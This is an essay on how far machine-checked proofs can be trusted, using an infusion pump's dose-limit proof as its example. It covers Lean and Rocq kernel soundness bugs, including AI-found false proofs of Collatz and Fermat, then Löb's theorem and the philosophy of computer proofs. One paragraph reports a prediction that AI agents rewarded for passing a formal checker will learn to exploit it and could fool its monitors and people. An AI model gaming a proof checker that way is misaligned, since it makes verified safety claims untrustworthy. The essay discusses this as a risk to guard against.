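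Checking took about five times as much computing as solving. A simple checker is easier to understand than a solver, but it isn't always faster. The checker used here never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. The result still depends on whether the team translated the colouring problem correctly into true-or-false constraints. For the pump, the corresponding risk is that the certificate is correct but the constraints leave out the patient's button.

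### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker. It concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It had no gaps, and a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a sentence that no sound system can prove, and reported the problem. Anyone could have used the same error to "prove" that a pump with no lockout keeps to its dose limit.

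de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the cause. Lean's users can define their own types of data, and the kernel has to check each definition. For one elaborate kind of definition, part of what the user had written dropped out before the kernel checked it, so something badly formed could go unnoticed there. Nanoda did check that part. But the week-old copy lacked a different check, an omission that Jeremy Chen had already reported and that a newer version had corrected. The material that Lean's kernel skipped happened to be something that the old nanoda accepted.

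Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had just become strong enough to find such errors.

The Lean developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a new version the same day. The notice, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), warned that the error could get past comparator and urged users to update nanoda too. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed unrelated errors in two programs, but that people have to keep both up to date.

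That is fair, but using the current version offers less protection than it seems to, because in mid-July the newest version of each program still contained its error. The pump will stay in hospitals for years, so the company should keep the exported derivation and recheck it whenever the checkers change.

Counting checkers can also mislead. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), which lists four checkers including the official kernel, disagreement between independent checkers exposes errors that neither would catch alone. But one of the four, lean4lean, had the same error as the kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from the kernel's. How likely two checkers are to fail together depends partly on how much code and design they share.

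Kumar's proof exposed one of several kernel errors found that summer. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July and noted that the error did not affect people who used comparator. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

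Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness errors, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof, and a sixth fixes a possible soundness error. The others make the kernel stricter or fix lesser problems. Two of the five errors could get past comparator if it ran without an external checker. More kernel fixes followed on 21 August in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness errors that OpenAI had found by AI testing, and that an OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different proofs of False.

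So many errors were probably found in a few weeks because AI had made the search easier, not because the kernel had suddenly got worse. Each fix removes an error that could have affected the pump's proof. But the same models can also write proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that AI agents trained with rewards for getting past a formal checker will learn to exploit the checker if it isn't robust. The paper also warns that a model trained to defeat both the Lean kernel and its monitors could probably fool many people as well.

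Only code that hands a definition directly to the kernel could trigger the Collatz error, because Lean's normal front end would have rejected the definition. Some people suggested restricting such code. De Moura considers this misguided. An attacker can bypass the front end by writing the compiled files directly or by changing the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

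### A contradiction from outside the kernel

In September, Lean accepted a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed the usual blue check marks. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits describes the discovery, made while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Each Lean function has a logical definition and may also have a compiled version that runs faster. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two versions could give different results. The proof used both results to derive a contradiction, and derived the theorem from that. The problem affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

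The proof used the result of a compiled calculation as an axiom, and that axiom was false, so the kernel itself made no mistake. The extra axiom appears in the proof's list of axioms, beside the three standard ones. Comparator would reject the proof if the engineer permitted only those three. The Collatz error could get past comparator even though comparator enforces the list of permitted axioms. An engineer who only listed the axioms would therefore have caught the problem in Ilunga's proof but not the one in Kumar's.

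The Lean developers proposed a fix for the more dangerous part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report and adopted it within roughly three hours. Fixing the mismatch between the two versions of the function took five days.

### The record in other systems

Lean isn't unusual in having such errors. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz affair, Paulson writes that people have found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could turn up any day.

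The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical errors since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20.0, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, contains 49 fixed errors, six unfixed ones and one more fixed error that probably nobody could have exploited. Of the 49, 19 were in the parts of Rocq that evaluate expressions and compare the results. One of these parts confused different cases of a data type that had more than 256. Another error made True and False look identical. Developers often complicate evaluation code to make it faster, so the engineer should prefer a slow checker with little complicated evaluation code.

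Some errors lasted for years. A mistake in the treatment of user-defined data types entered the code in May 2006, and the developers fixed it in January 2014. The list also has direct evidence that rechecking is useful. In 2014 Enrico Tassi found an error by running Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematics library. According to its entry, someone could have exploited the error by mistake. Four of the six unfixed errors don't affect coqchk.

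New entries keep appearing elsewhere. On 24 August 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) described an error, fixed in version 9.2.0, in the part of Rocq that checks whether recursive definitions terminate. The same day somebody reported another Rocq error to Fedora, a version of Linux. It was in the bookkeeping that keeps paradoxical definitions out of the logic. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that Fedora closed the report in October with a corrected package.

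These counts don't measure the proportion of accepted theorems that are false. Many of the errors arise only from a strange definition or a deliberate attack, and the Rocq developers judged that nobody would hit one of them by chance. A proof assistant without a public list of errors isn't necessarily safer, since its developers may not have looked as hard. The record does show that kernels can wrongly accept a proof, and that a separately written checker would often have exposed the error.

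Solvers and other automatic tools are larger than kernels, and their developers usually optimize them for speed. Besides the four solvers in which Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, there is evidence of errors from hardware design, where engineers use equivalence checkers to confirm that a circuit does the same as a C program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues on finding bugs in these checkers automatically. If the pump has a custom chip, its makers may well have used one. The engineer should ask whether the checker produces a certificate and, if it doesn't, repeat the comparison with a second tool.

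### Proving that the checker is correct

Another way to gain confidence in a checker is to prove that it follows the rules of its logic. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. The checker can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, Carneiro could begin to prove in Lean that the checker is correct.

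This work was still unfinished in August 2026, and the proof of consistency did not yet cover the family of definitions involved in the Collatz error. De Moura says that completing it would have exposed the error. This is plausible, because a proof that the checker rejects every badly formed definition can't succeed while the checker skips part of some definitions. By November, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof had soundness proofs relative to set theory, according to the Lean community's account of the Riemann proof.

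A verified checker provides much better evidence than one with few reported errors. But its correctness proof is itself long, and some checker has to accept it. A faulty checker that accepts a proof of False would also accept a proof of its own correctness. Using a different checker for that proof helps, preferably one for a different logic, but then the engineer is relying on the second checker.

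Pollack raised this problem in 1997. He considered verifying the checker and the compiler, operating system and processor it depends on. He agreed that this makes computers more reliable, but concluded that it can't by itself give someone a reason to believe a proof, because nobody could follow such a large verification without a trusted checker. He saw a possible solution in checking the verification on a computer simple enough for one person to understand completely. Even then, the proof would describe a model of the processor. The evidence that the actual chip behaves like the model comes from physics and testing, as it does for the pump's motor.

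## From "a proof exists" to "it is true": the logical step

Suppose the checker never makes a mistake. If it accepts the pump's file, then a derivation of the dose limit exists. The engineer still has to infer that the limit holds, a step most people would take without noticing. A consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove in general that a statement is true if it has a derivation, even a derivation in that same system. The reason for this also explains why having the file is better than only being told that the limit was proved.

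### A machine that may act only on a proof

Suppose the pump company automates its releases with a machine that may unlock a pump only after proving the dose limit, A, in a formal system, S. To save time, the machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can establish that the assistant works correctly, so it can derive "A is provable in S". But its rule requires it to prove A itself, and it can't derive A from the statement that A is provable.

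Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes this problem, which he adapted from a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The machine may act once it has fetched the derivation and checked every line. The puzzle is that it has to run the whole check even though it can already derive the result. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle and applies it to AI agents that build other agents. It asks whether the first agent can prove that agents with the same axioms will reach only true conclusions.

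The pump's derivation is easy to fetch. But Weaver also considers a machine that has a short proof that some procedure would generate a derivation of A, where the derivation itself is too long for any computer to write out. That machine can't act on its own ability to prove A.

The machine lacks the *soundness schema*, which consists of all sentences of the form "if A is provable in S, then A". The instance about the dose limit would be enough to get from the report to the limit. But by Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, if S proves "if A is provable in S, then A", then S already proves A. S therefore can't prove the instance in any case where it would help.

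### Löb's theorem, line by line

A formal proof is a string of symbols, so logicians can give each one a code number. "The number p codes a correct proof of A" is then a statement of arithmetic, and a program can check it for any given p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that "A is provable" means that some number p codes a correct proof of A. Logicians write "A is provable" as □A.

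The proof works for any system that satisfies three derivability conditions. The simplest well-known example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, gives the reasons for each condition.

1. If S proves A, then S proves □A. The derivation of A has a code number, and S can confirm by calculation that this number codes a derivation of A.
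2. S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). To get a derivation of B, join a derivation of A → B to a derivation of A and add B as the last line.
3. S proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, but now as a theorem of S. Proving it takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any property that S can express, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that S proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The lemma therefore gives a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then A".

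Now suppose that S proves □A → A. Then S also proves each of these lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → A) (diagonal lemma)
2. L → (□L → A) (one direction of line 1)
3. □(L → (□L → A)) (line 2, condition 1)
4. □L → □(□L → A) (line 3, condition 2)
5. □L → (□□L → □A) (line 4, condition 2)
6. □L → □□L (condition 3)
7. □L → □A (lines 5 and 6)
8. □A → A (the supposition)
9. □L → A (lines 7 and 8)
10. L (line 9 and the other direction of line 1)
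11. □L (line 10, condition 1)
12. A (lines 9 and 11)

The argument applies to any statement A. If S proved "if the limit is provable, then it holds" for a pump with no lockout, S would also prove that this pump keeps to the limit. When A is 0 = 1, line 8 amounts to the claim that S is consistent, so a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

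The chapter compares the argument to an old trick with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists, because that is what the sentence implies. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence claims. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. L has "provable" where the trick has "true", so the argument also needs line 8 to get from "provable" to "true".

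Löb's theorem gives no reason to doubt sentences of the form "if A is provable, then A". If S is sound, all of them are true, but S can prove one only when it also proves A. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle in which the theorem seems to give (□A → A) → A for every A. Every unprovable sentence would then be true, including 2 = 1, because □A → A holds automatically when □A is false. The mistake is at line 11 of the derivation, which uses Condition 1. That condition applies only to sentences that S proves. If line 8 is merely an assumption, S has not proved line 10, so line 11 doesn't follow.

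### A system that asserts a proof that doesn't exist

This caution matters because a system can prove "A is provable" without having a derivation of A. One example is T, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is T. A contradiction in T would mean that Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem excludes.

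T proves that Peano arithmetic has a derivation of 0 = 1. Every derivation in Peano arithmetic is also a derivation in T, so T proves "0 = 1 is provable in T". But no such derivation exists. *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) gives this as the standard example of a system where a sentence doesn't follow from the claim that it is provable.

T is consistent because its false axiom doesn't specify a number. The axiom amounts to "some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1". T can prove for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on that the number does not code such a derivation, but even all these proofs together do not refute the axiom.

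Everything follows from 0 = 1, so T also proves "A is provable in T" for every sentence A. A release machine that used T could derive "the dose limit is provable" for a pump with no lockout, and if its rule treated that as sufficient for release, it would unlock the pump. Nobody would choose T for safety work, but testing T for contradictions would never expose the problem, because T is consistent.

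### When the machine has the derivation

The difficulty disappears once the machine has a particular derivation to check. For any file d, S proves "if d is a derivation of A, then A". *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (Nogina, 2014) proves this in two cases. If d is a derivation of A, then S proves A, and therefore also proves the whole sentence. If d is not a derivation of A, then S can prove that by calculation, and the whole sentence follows because an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. Artemov turns this into an algorithm that checks d and writes out the corresponding proof. The algorithm doesn't assume that S is sound or even consistent, so it works for T as well.

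S proves "if d is a derivation of A, then A" for each particular file d, but it does not prove the single statement "if some file is a derivation of A, then A", and the whole obstacle therefore lies in the word "some". If the release machine checks the four-million-line file itself, it has the dose limit as a theorem and may unlock the pump. If it receives only the word "proved", it has "the dose limit is provable" and must stop. This is a reason to ask a solver for a certificate even if the solver has no bugs.

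A vendor could also offer something in between, a short derivation x of the sentence "A is provable". Nogina shows that for each such x, Peano arithmetic proves "if x is a derivation of 'A is provable', then A". This doesn't help the machine whose derivation of A is too long to write out, because anyone who had a proof of that conditional could add a short check of x and get a complete proof of A. If all proofs of A are too long, so is every proof of the conditional. For T the principle is false, since T has a derivation of "0 = 1 is provable" and no derivation of 0 = 1.

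Or suppose the vendor keeps the file d and reports only that somebody has proved, in S, that d is a derivation of A. The report names a particular file, but the machine still can't conclude A from it. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) shows this by taking A to be 0 = 1. The step from the report to A is then equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. Each further "it is provable that" in front of the report requires a stronger consistency assumption, and by Nogina's results the full soundness schema is stronger than all of them. The company should therefore insist on the file itself and run the check on its own machine.

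### Accepting provability as a licence

The simplest remedy is to change the rule instead of the logic. The designers could let the machine unlock the pump when it has proved any of A, "A is provable", "it is provable that A is provable", and so on. This rule covers both the assistant's report and the derivation that is too long to write. The designers then rely on their own belief that S is sound, which is reasonable for Peano arithmetic but would be disastrous for T.

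Weaver shows that even with this rule, the machine can't act in some cases where it should be able to. The dose limit covers every 60-minute window. Suppose the pump's clock counts in ticks, and let A(n) be the statement that the limit holds for the window starting at tick n. The assistant might prove "for every n, A(n) is provable". The machine needs "for every n, A(n)", or at least a proof that this single sentence is provable, and it may be unable to get either. Each window could have its own proof by calculation even if no single proof covers them all. Weaver compares this to the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 nines. A computer can settle that for any given n, but there may be no general reason why it holds for every n.

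No consistent system S that includes Peano arithmetic can always derive "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, A(n) is provable in S". Let A(n) be "n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every A(n) is provable, as follows. If n doesn't code such a derivation, a calculation proves that it doesn't. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If S could then derive "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

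The machine might also prove "A, or A is provable" without proving either A or "A is provable". It ought to act whichever is true, but the new rule doesn't apply. Deleting every "it is provable that" and treating what remains as permission to act doesn't work either. Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. With the deletions, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

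### Counting the reports

The assistant may have its own assistant, which may have another. If a report gives the number of times "it is provable that" is applied to A, the machine can work out the corresponding sentence and check it against its rule. If the report gives only that A is provable at some depth, the machine can't do this, and the word "some" is again the obstacle.

Benya Fallenstein, who discussed Weaver's idea with him, told a parable suggesting that the machine is partly right to refuse. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. She has no proof, but she heard it from her thesis adviser and has verified that the adviser reasons exactly as she does and states theorems only after proving them. The adviser heard it from her own adviser, whom she had verified in the same way. In this world history has no beginning, so the chain of advisers goes back forever. Each of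 them counts the previous adviser's word as a proof, and nobody has ever proved the theorem, which could even be 0 = 1.

A count prevents such an endless chain. If an adviser passes on a theorem with the number 1,584, her student has to pass it on with at least 1,585. The numbers fall by at least one with every step back, so within 1,585 steps somebody must have the derivation. For the pump, the count could be a record of who told whom, ending with the person who ran the checker and the file it accepted.

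One objection is that the world has no endless chains of advisers. Fallenstein answers that standard mathematics can describe such chains, so a system that allowed the advisers' reasoning could turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction. That is convincing for a rule of inference inside S, but less so for a company's rule about when to release a pump, because the company has finitely many suppliers. Another objection is that over an infinite history someone would surely have noticed if the theorem were false. But the advisers stand for programs that follow fixed rules, none of which makes them look for a counterexample.

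The most important practical objection is that people and machines make mistakes. Confidence should therefore fall a little with every report in the chain, until somebody needs more certainty and asks for the proof. The parable depends on every report being perfect, which this objection denies. The objection still supports the parable's advice, because people can ask for the proof only if someone has kept it.

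### Using a stronger system

The release machine could also work in a stronger system than its assistant does. Let S⁺ be S with the whole soundness schema for S added as axioms. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) explains that adding these axioms to a consistent system makes it strictly stronger. In S⁺ the machine can infer A directly from "A is provable in S". If S is sound, so is S⁺.

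But S⁺ can't prove the soundness schema for S⁺. The machine can trust an assistant that uses S, but not an exact copy of itself, and the assistant's own assistant would need a system weaker than S. The designers can add another schema to get S⁺⁺, then another, then combine them all and keep extending the result. Artemov uses a result of the logician Solomon Feferman to find that verifying all these extensions would take the original system plus every true sentence of the form "all numbers have this property", where a program can check whether any given number has the property. No program can list all those sentences, so no usable formal system covers all the extensions.

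Anyone who doubts a system S has at least as much reason to doubt a stronger system S⁺, so a soundness proof for S in S⁺ should not reassure them. Similarly, the soundness proofs for the two Lean checkers still require trust in set theory.

Artemov mainly discusses proof assistants that let people add new rules of inference, where the tower is a practical problem. Suppose the pump's vendor wants a shortcut rule that goes directly from two facts about the control code to a limit on the dose. The vendor could prove "whenever the two facts are provable, the limit is provable". But to rely on the rule, one has to assume that whatever S proves to be provable really is provable, and S can't show that about itself. Following Artemov's recommendation, the engineer can instead ask the vendor for a program, with a proof in S that it turns any derivations of the two facts into a derivation of the limit.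 Anyone can then expand a proof that uses the shortcut into an ordinary one, so no new assumption is necessary.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own remedy is to add a symbol for "assertible" to S. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a derivation in some particular system. His axioms include A → "A is assertible". They also make "for every n, A(n)" assertible exactly when each A(n) is assertible, and B assertible if both A and A → B are.

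Weaver leaves out the axiom "if A is assertible, then A" because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that depend on the axiom itself. He also doesn't assume that every sentence containing the new symbol is either true or false. Without these restrictions the system would be inconsistent, as shown by a sentence K that amounts to "K is not assertible". If K holds, then K is assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts K. So K is false. With the missing axiom, the falsity of K would imply that K is not assertible, which is what K states, so K would also be true.

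The last axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The extended system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through a derivation line by line, from assertible axioms to assertible conclusions. Finally, Weaver changes the machine's rule so that whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too.

This solves all his original problems. The machine derives from the assistant's report that the dose limit is assertible, and it unlocks the pump. It derives from "for every n, A(n) is provable" that each A(n) is assertible, and then that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. It derives from "A, or A is provable" that A is assertible in either case.

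Weaver proves that if S is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency of S is not enough for this guarantee. If S is T, the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, and the machine may unlock any pump. Weaver also observes that if S is consistent, his axioms do not rule out that every sentence is assertible. The machine therefore still has to rely on the people who chose S for the assumption that S is sound. Weaver provides a consistent way for the machine to use that assumption, which is more than the other changes to the rule achieve.

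Weaver doesn't fully solve the problem of assistants that act. Before the release machine lets an assistant unlock pumps, it must verify every decision the assistant will make, not just one report. One solution he offers is to let the assistant think but not act. The other is to give successive machines a sequence of rules, each with one fewer "it is assertible that" than the last, starting from a number that the system never specifies. He describes this system as nonstandard. For a pump company, it is much simpler to keep the unlocking in one place.

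### Probabilities

Another approach is to give up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that there is a way to assign probabilities to all sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, that is right about its own values to within any margin of error, however small. The margin avoids the paradoxes, because a sentence such as "my probability is below one half" leads to a contradiction only if the assignment is exactly right about itself. But their proof doesn't provide a program that computes the probabilities.

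*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) does give a program for computing probabilities, which it treats as prices. A share in the claim that the dose limit holds pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 90 cents on some day means a probability of 90%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps proving sentences. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program could follow makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that its program's prices meet this condition.

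*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market like this would price provability instead of truth if shares paid out when the prover proved the sentence. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has proved so far. A sentence that nobody can prove or refute can therefore have a price between $0 and $1, and the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1 in the long run.

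Logical inductors have a weaker form of self-trust in place of the soundness schema. In an example from *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer version of the paper, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later give that sentence a probability above 95%. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, because a sentence about its own future probability would otherwise be a counterexample.

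Logical inductors can also become confident before a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who began to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones. If the prover is consistent, a logical inductor learns to expect no contradiction from it within any computable number of steps set in advance. An engineer might come to rely on a prover that has been right for years in a similar way.

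But these results all concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues list the poor bounds on how long that takes among the drawbacks. A logical inductor could still have a badly wrong probability for this pump when the engineer has to sign. The theory also doesn't give her a figure to write on the release form.

### Does accepting the axioms commit you to soundness?

The release machine is stuck because its rule confines it to S, but the engineer can reason outside S. If she believes that the axioms are true and that the rules derive only truths from truths, she can conclude that every line of every derivation is true, including the conclusion. S can't reproduce this argument because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, it can't define truth for its own sentences. In a 1951 lecture, quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel argued that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct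 also sees that it is consistent, and so knows something that the axioms don't prove.

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for people reasoning about what they know, as Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The standard logic of knowledge assumes that whatever you know is true, and it implies that if you know something, you know that you know it. If you add sentences that refer to themselves, the twelve lines above work with "known" in place of "provable" and lead to the absurd result that you know everything. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics to avoid this. The engineer's argument for soundness doesn't have this problem because it is about S, not about all of her own reasoning, which includes that argument.

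A *reflection principle* is an axiom or rule that lets one go from "A is provable" to A. Local reflection is the soundness schema, adopted as a set of axioms. Uniform reflection is stronger and covers statements about all numbers at once: for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n). It would let the release machine go from "every window's limit is provable" to "every window is within the limit". Feferman, who studied the effect of adding such principles repeatedly, thought they make explicit what a person who accepts S has already accepted. Philosophers call this the *implicit commitment thesis*.

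In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) argue for the thesis from two modest-looking assumptions. The first, Invariance, is that two systems carry the same commitments if a fast program can convert the derivations of each into derivations of the other, and a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it does. The second, Reflection, is that if this weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system commits you to "for every n, A(n)".

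For each number d, S proves "if d codes a derivation of A, then A". Adding all these sentences to S as axioms gives a system that proves nothing new, so by Invariance it has the same commitments as S. Because each of these sentences is an axiom of the new system, by Reflection its commitments include the soundness schema for A, "for every d, if d codes a derivation of A, then A". The same argument with A(n) in place of A gives uniform reflection.

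The philosopher Walter Dean has argued against the thesis. A person might accept Peano arithmetic because she thinks it contains exactly what one can know just from understanding the counting numbers. That is a coherent reason to accept every theorem, and it would also lead her to treat the soundness of Peano arithmetic as a further question. She could resist the argument above by denying Invariance, since two systems with the same theorems can have axioms that she accepts for different reasons. She could also deny Reflection, which goes from all the separate cases to a general statement, the step that S itself can't take. So the argument shows what else you must accept if you already find that step natural, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't.

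Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza take a position in between. On their view, accepting a system always commits you to a fixed core, which includes the claim that its axioms are true. Whether it also commits you to reflection principles depends on your reasons for accepting the system. This seems right, and it means the engineer can ask why she accepts Lean's axioms. If she accepts them because she thinks they are true, she should accept that they lead to true theorems. If she accepts them only because mathematicians use them and nothing has gone wrong, her evidence comes from experience, and she needs to know how much soundness it has to support.

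### How much soundness the dose limit needs

For the pump, if the model advances in clock ticks, the consistency of S is enough to conclude from S's proof that the dose limit holds in the model. Suppose the limit were false in the model. Then there would be a run, with particular settings and button presses, in which more than 10 ml flowed within 60 minutes. S could prove, step by step, that this run breaks the limit. But S has also proved the limit, so S would be inconsistent. Łełyk and Nicolai note the general fact that reflection is equivalent to consistency for sentences of the form "every number passes this check", where the check is a simple enough calculation.

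The engineer therefore doesn't have to decide whether infinite sets exist or whether every axiom of Lean is true. She only has to believe that the axioms don't lead to a contradiction within a certain length. If the dose limit were false, the four million lines plus the calculation for one bad run would be enough to reach one. Mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction of any length.

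Other safety claims need more than consistency. Suppose the company also proves that the motor eventually stops after every alarm. If this is false, there is a run in which the motor never stops after an alarm, and no finite calculation can show that. A consistent system could therefore prove the claim even though it is false, just as T proves that there is a derivation of 0 = 1. The engineer can avoid this problem by asking for a proof with a time limit, such as "The motor stops within two seconds of every alarm." This claim is more useful for a pump, and consistency is enough for it because a single bad run would refute it.

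## Believing a proof nobody has read: what justifies it and what it leaves out

If a program accepts the file, the engineer may conclude that a derivation exists, and therefore that the dose limit holds in the model. But nobody has read the file's four million lines. Her only evidence that they form a derivation is that the program accepted them, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what sort of evidence that is.

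### The four-colour debate

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem started the argument over whether to believe a proof nobody has read. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a fixed list. A program then showed, for each arrangement on the list, that a map containing it can't be the smallest, because some smaller map would need five colours too. So no map needs five colours. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report 1,834 cases and more than a month of computing time.

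In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four color theorem (4CT) was a new kind of mathematics. He wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT" (quoted in Tanswell and Berg, 2025, *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*). In his view, anyone who believes the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. People learn that from experience with computers, much as they learn that a thermometer works. Tymoczko concluded that knowledge of the theorem is *empirical*, meaning that it depends on observation. Mathematicians had always taken their theorems to be *a priori*, or justified by reasoning alone.

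Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that ordinary proofs have the same weakness. A reader who accepts a long calculation in a journal assumes that a person carried it out correctly, and people learn from experience how far to trust that assumption. In Wong's summary of the reply, Tymoczko's argument would make typical mathematical proofs empirical too. The earlier history of the four-colour problem supports Detlefsen and Luker. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, recall that Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and that Percy Heawood found the fatal mistake eleven years later.

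In the pump example, Tymoczko's premise would be that a checker like Lean's accepts only real derivations. The engineer has empirical evidence for this from the record of errors, fixes and rechecks. Detlefsen and Luker's reply implies that the engineer is in much the same position as someone who reads an ordinary long proof. Both sides assume that if you rely on something fallible, its reliability becomes one of your premises, but the philosopher Tyler Burge denied this.

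### Burge's comparison with memory

Suppose a mathematician on page 40 of a proof needs a lemma from page 3. She remembers proving it and carries on. Burge (1993), in *Content preservation*, discusses Descartes's remark that in a long deduction we no longer see all the links at once and only remember having gone through them. Burge sets aside Descartes's claim that the result is certain but agrees that it is a priori.

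His reason is that the mathematician believes the lemma because of the argument on page 3, and her memory only keeps that argument available, without adding a premise. Duede and Davey point out that if "my memory is reliable" were a premise, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories. She may also rely on her memory without testing it first, as long as she has no reason to doubt it.

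Burge calls this kind of warrant *entitlement*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that a person can be entitled to a belief without being able to state, or even understand, what entitles her. But the ability she relies on must be reliable in normal conditions, whether or not she can show that it is, and she loses the entitlement if she learns that something has gone wrong. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, stresses that on Burge's view observation can overturn an a priori warrant even though observation contributed nothing to that warrant.

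In a 1998 paper Burge extended this to computers. Appel and Haken understood exactly what their program did with each case, because it did what they would have done by hand given enough time. So Burge counted the program, like memory, as a resource for reasoning, and held that such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed". On this view Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the reasoning the program did for them, and needed no premise about computers. They had to test the program first, but Duede and Davey, who defend Burge here, treat the tests as establishing that it does the right reasoning, not as part of the reason for believing the theorem.

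The pump's engineer can't keep using one checker to verify another forever, and an entitlement would let her trust one without doing so. But in Burge's example, Appel and Haken designed a program to carry out their own method. The engineer didn't write Lean's kernel and probably hasn't read it, so her position is more like that of someone who heard about the theorem from them.

### Testimony

Burge originally thought that people could also gain a priori knowledge by being told something. On that view, if a mathematician knows a theorem a priori and tells you, you could know it a priori too, because hearing the words merely gives you access to the mathematician's warrant, as memory gives you access to your own earlier reasoning.

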